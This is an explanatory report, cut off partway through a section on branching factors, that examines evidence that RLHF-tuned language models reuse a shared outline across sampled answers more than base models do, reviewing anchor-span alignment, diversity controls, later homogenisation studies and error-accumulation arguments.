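# Do RLHF language models plan long texts with an implicit outline, and do base models differ?

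## The claim and the two kinds of model it compares

A large language model writes text in small steps, with a random choice at each step, so it can give different answers to the same question. How much those answers differ depends on how the model was trained. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The base version had learned only to continue existing text. The other was then trained further on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each version answered 80 short questions, 100 times per question.

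Asked about the main differences between Python and JavaScript, the RLHF version gave answers that nearly all ran through the same long stretches of wording, verbatim and in the same order, with freer text in between. A question about gene editing with CRISPR-Cas9 produced the same picture. The base version's 100 answers to the CRISPR question had no such stretch in common, even under a setting that made its text less varied. (The diagrams label the tuned model only "Llama 2 70B RLHF". It is very probably Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own dialogue version, since an appendix uses the label in that sense.)

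Li and colleagues called the recurring stretches anchor spans and interpreted them as the visible part of an "implicit blueprint", something like a bullet-point outline that holds a long answer together. We can use the term "shared outline" for the pattern itself, in which many answers make the same key points in the same order. This term leaves the cause open, and a plan inside the model is one possibility.

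### Predicting the next token

The small steps are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these step-by-step probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

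Training a base model means adjusting its parameters to make this product high for real text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports training on 2 trillion tokens of such text. The formula holds for any distribution over texts, including the texts of a writer who works from a finished outline. The fact that a model produces one token at a time is therefore not evidence for or against planning.

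Nothing in this training teaches a model to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In another of his examples, Llama 3.1 405B Base had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, an executive order, a gambling law and calendar notes on 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later training stages, gave Bush's name and dates in two sentences and stopped.

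Turning a model's probabilities into text requires a rule for picking tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeat itself in loops. Drawing at random from the full distribution made the text drift into incoherence, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from that set. A lower p gives less varied text because it keeps fewer tokens. For example, if the three most likely next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1, p = 0.9 keeps all three, while p = 0.7 keeps only the top two.

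Because RLHF text is less varied, Li and colleagues sampled the base model at p = 0.7 and the RLHF model at p = 0.9, which gave the two a similar diversity of n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a 25-gram is about a sentence. The difference between the models is even larger when both use the same p.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model can have low perplexity on text it generated itself as well as on human-written text, and this ability to predict its own text is important to the blueprint argument.

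### From a base model to an RLHF model

Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but trains the model only on questions or instructions followed by good responses. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting such examples at 27,540, after finding that the model's own answers were often competitive with those their annotators wrote.

RLHF starts from there. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one; Meta collected over a million such comparisons for Llama 2 Chat. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single score r that reproduces these choices. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its training minimises

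−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. With the reward model in place, the developers can score as many fresh answers as they like without asking a human.

Meta used the scores in two ways. Rejection sampling generates several answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model on it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the parameters so that tokens in high-scoring answers become more likely. Meta used rejection sampling alone in the early rounds of Llama 2 Chat and added PPO later. For rejection sampling, Meta generated answers only with the 70B model and trained the smaller Chat models on the ones it selected. A shared outline in the 7B Chat model is therefore not fully independent of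 one in the 70B model.

Lambert points out that instruction tuning updates the model token by token against a fixed text, whereas RLHF grades the complete response. RLHF also penalises the model for drifting too far from its state at the start of this stage. The usual objective is expected reward minus β times a measure of distance between the current and starting models' output distributions, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Grading the whole answer is one reason to suspect that RLHF might favour planning, though it could just as easily favour following a familiar pattern.

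Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, and reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms. The blueprint paper's "RLHF models" include models trained without reinforcement learning in the strict sense. One is from the Tulu 2 family, which Ivison, Wang and colleagues built from Llama 2 by instruction tuning and, for the preference-trained members, DPO (*Camels in a Changing Climate*, 2023). Another comes from OLMo, an openly documented model adapted by instruction tuning followed by DPO (*OLMo*, 2024). From here on, this report uses "RLHF model" in the same wide sense.

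Li and colleagues compared a base model with a Chat model, the two ends of the training sequence, but did not measure shared outlines in the instruction-tuned model between them. We therefore cannot tell from their result how much of the outline comes from training on preferences and how much from learning to answer questions at all.

### Three claims in one

The paper's abstract puts forward as a "potential explanation" that "to perform coherent long-form generation, RLHF models restrict randomness via implicit blueprints". The strength of the wording varies. One section heading states flatly that agent models think ahead. The body says that RLHF models "seem to" construct blueprints, and the closing remarks on ethics speak of some evidence that they "may indeed be planning". It helps to pull apart three claims, each of which asks for more than the one before:

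1. Many answers to one prompt share an outline.
2. Before the model writes a later point, it already holds information about that point internally.
3. That information shapes what the model writes first, so that the earlier text leads up to the later point.

Counting repeated passages can settle the claim about a shared outline, and the diagrams are strong evidence for it on the prompts they cover. The other two claims concern the inside of the model and need other tools. As a model processes a token, each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from which the model eventually derives its next-token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property in the hidden states, such as which word will come five tokens later. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether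 it does, researchers intervene by altering the hidden states while the model is writing and checking whether the text changes as expected if the model were following the supposed plan.

Li and colleagues ran a probe, on the 7B models, and could read upcoming tokens more accurately from the RLHF model than from the base model. It reached at most three tokens past the one the model was about to produce. That is a phrase, where the outline of a long answer stretches over hundreds of tokens. They also offered an unexciting reason for the result, namely that RLHF models write text that is easier to predict. So the paper gives thin support for information held in advance, at least at the scale of an outline. For the claim that such information shapes earlier text it gives no direct evidence, since it reports no intervention on hidden states. (What should count as planning in the first place needs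 more care than this list gives it.)

Each of the three claims includes the comparison that base models do less of this. For the shared outline, the comparison looks well supported in the Llama 2 models. The diagrams don't establish it for planning, because they show how much samples agree with each other, not how each one is organised. The base model's samples vary widely, which shows that they have no common outline, but each sample might still follow a different outline of its own, settled early.

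### Predicting versus acting

The blueprint is part of a larger thesis. Li and colleagues call a base model a world model because it estimates what might come next in any document. They call an RLHF model an agent model because it has been adapted to act towards goals in a conversation. They argue that a model adapted in this way loses some of its ability to predict documents in general.

Their evidence that RLHF makes models worse at predicting text is fairly direct. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news stories published after the models were developed, and chat data. The RLHF models predicted all four categories worse than the base models they came from. This is expected on web text but more surprising on chat and instruction data, which resemble what RLHF models usually write. Further next-token training on the same kinds of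 text did not close the gap.

Perplexity could mislead here if RLHF had only exaggerated the probabilities without changing their ranking. To check, the team had each model predict the last word of narrative passages and counted how many wrong tokens it ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.62 in the base model to 9.99 after RLHF for Llama 2 7B, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70B model, so the ranking had worsened too. The share of exactly correct words fell much more at 7B, from 68.4% to 56.7%, than at 70B, from 67.6% to 66.5%.

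Li and colleagues propose the blueprint as the reason for this loss. Probabilities over all possible texts sum to one, so the more probability a model gives to texts with its anchor spans, the less it has for texts without them. They think this concentration is useful because an agent must be able to predict its own later actions to carry a long answer through to its goal, and a narrow set of likely continuations makes those actions predictable. A world model must instead keep all the uncertainty that real documents have. They therefore infer that a model of fixed capacity would still face this trade-off under better methods of adaptation.

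That last step is an argument that no experiment in the paper tests. The perplexity results don't show planning either. They show that RLHF models concentrate probability on fewer continuations. We would expect this equally whether the models planned or had only learned phrasings that annotators liked.

### How far the 2024 evidence reaches

Li and colleagues list two limitations: they tested a narrow range of models and adaptation methods, and they could not afford to repeat training runs. The diagrams of anchor spans show only Llama 2, at 7B and 70B, and OLMo appears by name only in the perplexity tests.

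The narrowing of probability, at least, is not limited to Llama 2. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step and found it two to five times smaller in tuned models than in base models. They mainly tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, and report that the findings also hold for the OLMo-2 and Qwen families. Holtzman is an author of both papers, so this is a follow-up from the same line of work. The team also suggests that tuning mostly steers a model onto narrow paths already present in the base model. If they are right, the two kinds of model differ more in their default behavior than in their abilities.

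Training has changed considerably since Llama 2 Chat. Lambert describes newer recipes with many more rounds, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and specialist models that developers train separately and then merge into one. Many of these models write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can include an explicit outline. A result from Llama 2 may or may not hold for them, and the 2024 paper is best read as the starting point for the question. Li and colleagues claimed no more for their study of blueprints, noting that "dedicated work will be required to fully characterize this process".

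## How shared passages across samples were measured

The evidence for a shared outline comes from comparing finished texts, so its strength depends on how they were compared. Li and colleagues used 80 questions released with Vicuna, an early open-source chatbot, and collected 100 answers to each from every model, or 8,000 texts per model. The prompts behind the published diagrams all ask for advice or an explanation, such as how to deal with stress, how to stay productive at home or how quantum computing works. Questions like these have fairly standard answers, so prompts for stories or opinions might have produced less agreement.

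### Counting repeated phrases

The simplest measure is how many answers share a phrase, regardless of where it occurs. For each prompt, the team found the n-gram that appeared in the most answers, counted how many of the 100 answers contained it, and averaged this count over the 80 prompts. For the RLHF model, the most common 10-gram appeared in 60% of answers on average, and the most common 25-gram in about a quarter.

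Li and colleagues add that almost twice as many RLHF answers as base answers shared a 10-gram. That would put the base model a little above 30%, so some of its answers also share text, even though its CRISPR diagram has no common stretch. Both results can be true because the diagrams show only shared stretches that sit at the same place in the answers, and because individual prompts can differ widely from the average over 80 prompts. Still, the diagrams show a starker contrast between the models than the raw counts do.

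A count of the most common n-gram is weak evidence for an outline, because it would be just as high if 60 answers shared only a stock opening sentence. A histogram of all the 10-grams is somewhat better evidence, since far more 10-grams recur in nearly every RLHF answer than in nearly every base-model answer. Li and colleagues themselves note that small changes in wording break a match and that the count ignores order, so they aligned the answers before comparing them.

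### Lining up a hundred answers

MAFFT is a program that biologists use to compare DNA or protein sequences. It writes the sequences one under another and inserts gaps so that similar stretches fall into the same columns. It can also align ordinary text, character by character. For example, "Python is easy to read" and "Python is very easy to read" largely stop matching after "Python is" when compared position by position. A five-character gap in the first phrase puts "easy to read" in the same columns in both.

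The team calculated a curve of overlap from each alignment. They dropped every column that fewer than 5 answers shared, and for each remaining column they calculated the proportion of answer pairs that matched. To combine prompts with long and short answers, they compressed each curve to 100 points, then averaged over all prompts and smoothed the result. The RLHF models had more overlap throughout the answers, especially at the beginning and the end.

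Li and colleagues interpret the rise at the end as the answers converging again after diverging in the middle. Averaging across prompts probably explains part of the curve's shape. Every answer begins at point 1 and ends at point 100, so agreement there adds up across prompts. In the middle, as the team notes, answers to different prompts converge at different points, and averaging flattens those peaks. The curve is therefore good evidence that the agreement extends beyond the first and last sentences, but it doesn't reliably show how strong the agreement is in the middle of any one answer.

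Any two English texts would overlap somewhat, because the program looks for matches and the alphabet is small. The base model's curve is a rough floor for this overlap. Dropping the columns with little agreement raises both curves, probably the base model's more, so if anything it makes the gap between them look smaller.

The caption of the overlap graph gives p = 0.9 for both models, but according to the text, the team controlled for diversity, which means p = 0.7 for the base model. If the caption is right, the graph compares the RLHF answers with much more varied base text, and low overlap in the base model would be expected. The diagrams of anchor spans are labeled p = 0.7 for the base model, so only the overlap curve is in doubt.

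### From columns to anchor spans

An anchor span is a stretch of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same place in the alignment in at least 20% of the answers. Thirty characters is five or six English words, so a span can be much shorter than a sentence. The same wording at two places in the alignment counts as two spans.

The team ranked the candidates by how many answers contained them, then by length, and picked up to six spans from the top for each diagram. After each pick they recounted the remaining candidates, so that no answer counted twice for overlapping spans. In the Sankey diagram, each span is a block, and bands connect the blocks. A band's thickness shows how many answers go from one span to the next, regardless of the text in between.

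In an invented example, three phrases recur across ten short answers about how to store bread: "Here are some tips for storing bread", "keep it in a paper bag at room temperature" and "freeze what you will not eat within two days". Each is longer than 30 characters. With ten answers, the 20% threshold is two answers.

| Invented answers | "Here are some tips…" | "keep it in a paper bag…" | "freeze what you will not eat…" |
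|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | verbatim | verbatim | verbatim |
| 6 | verbatim | verbatim | "put the rest in the freezer" |
| 7 | verbatim | "a bag on the counter is best" | verbatim |
| 8 | verbatim | verbatim, but after the freezing advice | verbatim |
| 9 | absent | verbatim | verbatim |
| 10 | absent | "leave the loaf out" | "store spare slices frozen" |

Answer 8 contains all three phrases, but it gives the two pieces of advice in reverse order. An alignment can insert gaps but cannot swap passages, so it can line up only one of the two with the other answers. If it lines up the freezing advice, the paper-bag phrase in answer 8 falls at a later position, where no other answer has it, so it does not count.

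The freezing phrase and the opening phrase each appear in 8 answers, and the paper-bag phrase appears in 7. The freezing phrase goes first because it is longer than the opening phrase. Its fragments, such as "what you will not eat within two days", drop out at the recount. In the finished diagram, six answers go from the opening phrase to the paper-bag phrase, six go from the paper-bag phrase to the freezing phrase, and two go straight from the opening phrase to the freezing phrase. Answer 10 is not in the diagram.

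All ten answers give both pieces of advice, nine of them in the same order, but the diagram shows both together in only six. Verbatim matching therefore undercounts a shared outline when the wording varies. It can also overcount, because the opening phrase becomes an anchor span even though it contains no advice. Whether anchor spans amount to an outline depends on their content.

The tidy order of the diagrams is also partly a product of the method. A single alignment has one sequence of columns for all the answers, so its anchor spans can only appear in one order, even though Li and colleagues list passages that change places among the things alignment software has to handle. If the answers had made their points in different orders, the diagram would have had fewer spans above the threshold, not bands running backwards. The diagrams are still some evidence of a shared order, because the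 RLHF diagrams contain several spans that most answers share, which heavy shuffling would have prevented.

### Whether the two models were equally varied

If one model's text is less varied in general, its answers will overlap more for that reason alone. The team chose a different p for each model to prevent this, and checked the match by the proportion of n-grams that are unique:

| Length of n-gram | 70B base, p = 0.7 | 70B RLHF, p = 0.9 | 7B base, p = 0.7 | 7B RLHF, p = 0.9 |
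|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 21.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 44.2% | 39.8% | 45.1% |

The match is close, but at 70B the base model is still slightly more varied, which could explain a little of its lower overlap. Judging by the figures for other settings, a p of about 0.66 would have matched the proportions of unique 4-grams. That correction is small compared with the one already made, since with both 70B models at p = 0.9 the proportions are 80.8% for the base model and 44.2% for the RLHF model.

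Unlike at 70B, the RLHF model at 7B has more unique 4-grams than the base model, yet its answers overlap more. A general lack of variety can't explain that result, so the 7B comparison is cleaner, although the body of the paper shows only the 70B diagrams.

The same percentage of shared text can come from a model that repeats itself a little everywhere or from one that repeats a few long passages in nearly every answer and varies the text between them. Li and colleagues wanted to distinguish these patterns, and they found the second in the RLHF text.

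The control leaves other, less desirable differences in place. When a base model gets stuck in a loop, it repeats n-grams within one answer, which lowers its percentage of unique n-grams without making any two answers more alike. Loops become more likely as p falls. Longer texts also tend to have a lower proportion of unique n-grams. And the control doesn't ensure that the base model answers the question. If one continuation is an answer and another is a list of further questions, they will not share an outline, regardless of how repetitive each one is.

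The models were matched for diversity on only one statistic, and some of the remaining gap may reflect the kind of document each model is writing. These caveats don't cast doubt on the difference between the models.

### Shared structure in different words

Measures of wording can miss shared plot. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes in AI* with 20 pairs of story passages. Four people judged whether the plot of one passage recurred in the other. The rank correlation between their judgements and a standard n-gram diversity score was only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the team asked GPT-4 the same question, its answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the people's judgements, a large difference, although the sample was small.

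The paper's opening example comes from Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 endings from the same starting point, and none resembled Kafka's. The policeman said to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. Many of these endings differ in wording, so anchor spans would catch only some of the repetition.

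To measure it, the team cut a story into segments, gave a model the first j segments and had it write 20 new continuations. GPT-4 then checked each continuation for a plot element similar to the one in some later segment i. The proportion that contained one is the echo score, p(i, j). The uniqueness of segment i is a weighted average over all the shorter beginnings:

SG(i) = −Σ λʲ log p(i, j) / Σ λʲ

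where j runs from 1 to i − 1 and λ is 0.9. Because λ is below 1, short beginnings count for more. An event gets a low score if the model keeps inventing it after seeing only the opening.

On 100 stories and television plot summaries, human-written segments scored well above those by GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. Repetition also occurred between the two models. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations used to score Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 on the summaries and 1.6 on the stories, compared with a gap of more than 6 between human and Llama 3 text. Rewording had little effect on the scores. After Llama 3 paraphrased ten human stories, their average score fell by 4%, while perplexity fell by 15%. A limitation is that the continuations used for scoring came from nucleus sampling at p = 0.5, a narrow setting that favours a model's most common plots.

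Xu and colleagues note that the echoes need not come in the same order, so they are evidence of shared content but not necessarily of a shared outline. Unlike the anchor-span method, the echo score measures how early in a text a later event becomes likely, which is closer to the question of planning than a comparison of finished answers. It is still a measure of behaviour, though, and an event can become likely early because the opening makes it an obvious continuation, even if the model planned nothing in advance.

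*QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that accounts for order and does not depend on wording. It uses a linguistic theory in which a text progresses by answering a series of implicit questions, called questions under discussion. Passages about two different people's careers, for example, might both answer the question "What were this person's main achievements?"

GPT-4o divides each text into segments, strips out names and details, and writes one or two such questions for each segment. It then finds the sentences in the other text that answer them. If four sentences answer a question and three are in the same segment, that segment scores 0.75 for the question. Averaging these scores over one segment's questions gives the pair's score in one direction. The final score for a pair of segments is the harmonic mean of the two directions, which is high only if each segment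 answers the other's questions.

Stories written for two of their prompts illustrate what this detects. In one prompt, the head of NASA must explain to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In the other, the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a story for each, and GPT-4o wrote one for the flat-Earth prompt. In all three, someone briefs a leader on the secret, explains why the public must not know, and dwells on the burden of preventing upheaval. A human author given the flat-Earth prompt wrote a series of memories instead, so the prompt did not require the structure the models used.

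For obituaries and stories, the team had human texts to compare, and the texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini were more like each other in structure than like the human ones. To measure shared order, the team counted templates, which are runs of consecutive segments in one text that match consecutive segments in another. Pairs of texts from two different models shared 0.8 to 1.2 runs of two segments on average, while pairs of a model text and a human text shared 0.3 to 0.9. The average model text had about six segments, so a run of four would be most of an outline. Runs of four were rare between different models, averaging about 0.1 per pair, and there were none between models and humans.

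The measure is better than the alternatives but still rough. Judged against alignments by six linguistics students, it had an F1 score of 0.38 out of 1. F1 combines the proportion of its matches that were right with the proportion of right matches it found. Matching single words scored 0.30, and asking GPT-4o-mini to rate the similarity scored 0.36. The comparison with human writing also uses only 10 human texts, which were on average more than twice as long as the models'.

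The more serious gap for the blueprint claim is that neither *Echoes in AI* nor *QUDsim* tested a base model. They show that tuned models reuse content and structure beyond the level of wording, and do so more than people, but they can't show that the tuning is responsible.

### Newer models and the missing baseline

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers far more language models, over 70, and discusses 25 of them in detail. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs, at p = 0.9. The team converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compared answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

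For 79% of the pairs of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The finding fits with that of Li and colleagues, but it concerns something else. An embedding reduces a whole answer to one point, so it doesn't explicitly record the order of ideas. Many of the requests also call for only a sentence or two, which leaves little room for an outline, and the main results don't compare base models with tuned ones.

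A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline. From answers shared by the original team, they picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and either 20% or 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the ideas.

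Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% of pairs above 0.8 under a sampling rule meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains after the correction, at two to three times the baseline rate, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests. A test that doesn't use embeddings also found similarity across answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, 90% of the original answers included a river. In a new set of answers from 15 newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, the figure was 81%.

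A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody in this exchange has a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but gave up on using them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The blueprint study has a milder form of the same gap, because Li and colleagues included a comparison with the base model but not with human writers. A hundred programmers asked about Python and JavaScript would probably make many of the same points too, since the question invites them, but they would be much less likely to use the same 25 tokens in a row. Measures of meaning catch paraphrases that the verbatim measure misses, but they also pick up similarity due to the topic. Verbatim matches are harder to attribute to the topic.

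Fortier, Chen and West (2026) did test base models in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, to find the stage of training at which answers become alike. West also co-wrote the blueprint paper, so this is not a fully independent check. The team used the same 100 requests, with 50 answers each, on two sizes of Tülu 3 and two of OLMo 3, whose developers released the model at each stage. After instruction tuning alone, most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7. The DPO stage and a last round of reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The ranking of requests by similarity also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

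This helps show how much of the agreement comes from training on preferences, which the 2024 comparison left open. Most of the similarity in meaning was there before that training began. This test doesn't show whether the same is true of a shared order of points in long answers, because it also used embeddings of whole answers.

Fortier and colleagues left base models out of the comparison of stages because a base model needs a special prompt to answer at all. They tested three base models separately, on one-line metaphors about five topics. When Llama 3.1 8B continued a plain lead-in to a metaphor about time, its metaphors varied widely. With the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the lead-in, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Under the same prompt, 85% of OLMo 3 7B's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3 8B's compared time to a thief. Metaphors on other topics converged less. For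 nostalgia, each model's most common image appeared in between 16% and 31% of its metaphors.

So a base model's variety depends heavily on how it is prompted, and a few words in the style of an assistant can remove much of it. The base-model diagrams of 2024 may have been empty partly because both models got the same bare question, which only the RLHF model had been trained to treat as a request. The metaphor test can't show how much this mattered, because it stopped every text at 30 tokens, far too short to contain an outline. Measuring the effect would require running the full procedure, including alignment and anchor spans, on long base-model answers that begin in the style of an assistant.

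## Why base-model text diverges and RLHF text does not

If a model chose between two equally likely tokens at every step, it could produce about a million different texts after 20 tokens, and two samples would almost never match. If the effective number of choices were 1.2 per step, there would be only about 38 likely texts, and a hundred samples would contain many duplicates. Divergence is this growth in the number of likely continuations as a text gets longer. Because the choices multiply, a modest difference per step becomes a very large one over a paragraph.

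Base models have more possible continuations than RLHF models because a short prompt could begin many kinds of document, and each kind could continue in many ways. When a base model samples an unlikely token, it must also continue from that token, which leads the text away from the other samples.

### What a question leaves open

One of the prompts in the blueprint study is "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" On the web, that sentence could be the headline of a magazine article, the first post in a forum thread, or an exam question followed by another. A base model gives some probability to each, because it was trained to match the documents that people write. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given a bare question repeat it, produce further questions, add background, or answer it in a form that people find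 unhelpful.

Li and colleagues make a similar point, and regard this openness as a strength in a model built for prediction. They add that base models react strongly to the most recent words, since nearby text usually predicts the next word better than distant text does. A stray phrase could therefore shift a sample from an article to a forum thread, and the original question, now further back, may have too little influence to reverse the change.

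Even a document that is clearly an answer can be written in different ways. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put yes-or-no questions on controversial topics to Llama 2 7B and its Chat version, five times each. Most of the base model's answers took one side. The Chat model more often presented both sides, and its answers were more consistent from sample to sample. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that the loss of diversity after tuning is largely explained by the removal of useless text and by this kind of aggregation, in which a single Chat answer combines points that were scattered over several base-model answers.

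To check whether the Chat model left out anything valuable, GPT-4 was used to rate how fully a Chat answer covered each base-model answer and how helpful the base-model answer was. The content missing from Chat answers came mostly from unhelpful base-model answers. That would explain why the same points recur in RLHF answers, but not why they recur in the same order, since the same points can be arranged in many ways.

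### Errors that the model builds on

An error in a sampled text stays in the context for everything that comes after it. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that a text of n tokens contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.001, the probability of at least one error is about 10% at 100 tokens, 63% at 1,000 and over 99% at 5,000. Li and colleagues use this argument to explain why base models diverge in long texts, but they print the formula as 1 − P(error)^ℓ, where ℓ is the length. This must be a slip, because with an error rate of 0.001 it would give 99.9% for a text of one token.

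The assumption of independence is doubtful. Li and colleagues themselves expect errors to snowball, and think the true error rate is much higher than the formula suggests. In training, a model continues only real text, but in use it continues its own, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that this mismatch makes errors accumulate as generated text gets longer, and that perplexity misses the effect because it averages over single steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats a text as acceptable as long as its total error stays within a fixed limit. A token that would be harmless in a clean text can therefore put a text over the limit if it has already drifted.

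However, the formula gives only the probability of at least one error. If e is the error rate in text that is still correct, snowballing doesn't change that probability, because it starts after the first error. It affects how bad the text becomes and how far the sample ends up from the others.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the formula from the other side and consider it far too pessimistic. They argue that most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and from what the text has already established, and that models often correct themselves further on. They separate the k key tokens, on which facts or logic depend, from the remaining n − k, and give each group its own error rate:

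P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a text's correctness depends on 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are never wrong. The text then has an 82% chance of being correct, however long it is. This argument requires the number of key tokens to stop growing at some point, or at least to grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. As their main evidence, they cite Fang and colleagues (2024), who found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But if that proportion held at every length, the number of key tokens would grow in step with the text, and the chance of being correct would again decay exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

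An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the damage from random sampling more directly. They gave models science and mathematics exam questions with five worked examples in the prompt, which made it clear what kind of text should follow. Under a narrow sampling rule, Llama 3 70B and its Instruct version did about equally well, with 78.0% and 78.5% of answers correct. When the team sampled from the full distribution, the base model fell to 63.5% and the Instruct version only to 75.9%. The difference between the drops was smaller in the 8B models, where Llama 3.1 fell from 54.0% to 37.0% and its Instruct version from 63.0% to 50.5%.

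Errors are probably the least important reason for divergence in the blueprint diagrams. Sampling the base model at p = 0.7 discards the unlikely tail, which contains most bad tokens, and an unusual but sensible word separates two samples just as well as an error does.

### Confidence on its own text and on human text

Li and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigns to its most likely next token. For RLHF models on their own text, this probability averaged nearly 0.9. For base models, it averaged well below 0.7, whether the text was their own or written by people.

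If the most likely token had the same probability at every step, a model would choose it throughout a 25-token sentence about 7% of the time at a probability of 0.9, and about once in 7,500 attempts at 0.7. Nucleus sampling widens this gap. With p = 0.9, sampling always picks any token with a probability of 0.9 or more, so many of the RLHF model's steps involve no randomness. Runs of such steps would produce the long verbatim passages that many samples share.

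Li and colleagues counted how many tokens had a probability above 10⁻⁸ at each step. RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than base models on their own text, but slightly more on human text. These results suggest that RLHF does not simply sharpen every prediction, which would have lowered the count on both. The concentration instead depends on the context, and an RLHF model stays in contexts where it is confident by writing in its own style.

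The count is a crude measure, though, because it mostly describes the far tail of the distribution, which has little to do with whether two samples diverge. A token with probability 10⁻⁸ is sampled about once in a hundred million draws, although Li and colleagues describe the tokens above the threshold as having a non-trivial chance of being sampled.

The team also tested self-predictability, or how well a model predicts its own text. Each model continued passages from 11 collections of text, and the RLHF models had lower perplexity on their own continuations than the base models had on theirs. To check whether lower diversity explained this, the team compared the 70B models again after matching their diversity. The RLHF model, sampled at p = 0.9, was still more confident than the base model, even when the base model always took its most likely token. That setting favors the base model because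 it tends to produce repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

RLHF models are confident about their own text, but they predict text by other writers worse than base models do, even after further training on it. Better knowledge of how documents continue should have improved those predictions, so it probably doesn't explain the narrowing.

When guessing the last words of narrative passages, the RLHF models needed more guesses than the base models at both sizes. If we assume that every exactly correct answer counts as zero wrong guesses, the 7B base model made about 24 wrong guesses per missed passage and the 7B RLHF model about 23. This suggests that the 7B RLHF model needed more guesses overall because it missed more passages, since its misses were no worse than the base model's.

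At 70B, the share of exactly correct answers hardly changed, but the average number of wrong guesses on a missed passage rose from about 19 to about 26. The larger model mostly kept the right first choice but got worse at ranking the alternatives. This fits training that concentrated probability on the top continuation at the expense of the rest, although a few very bad misses could also have raised these averages.

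### The branching factor

The opening example of this section assumed a fixed number of equally likely choices. Real models have unequal probabilities that change at every step, so Yang and colleagues use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to calculate an equivalent number. If H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts of N tokens for a given prompt, the branching factor is

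B = exp(H / N)

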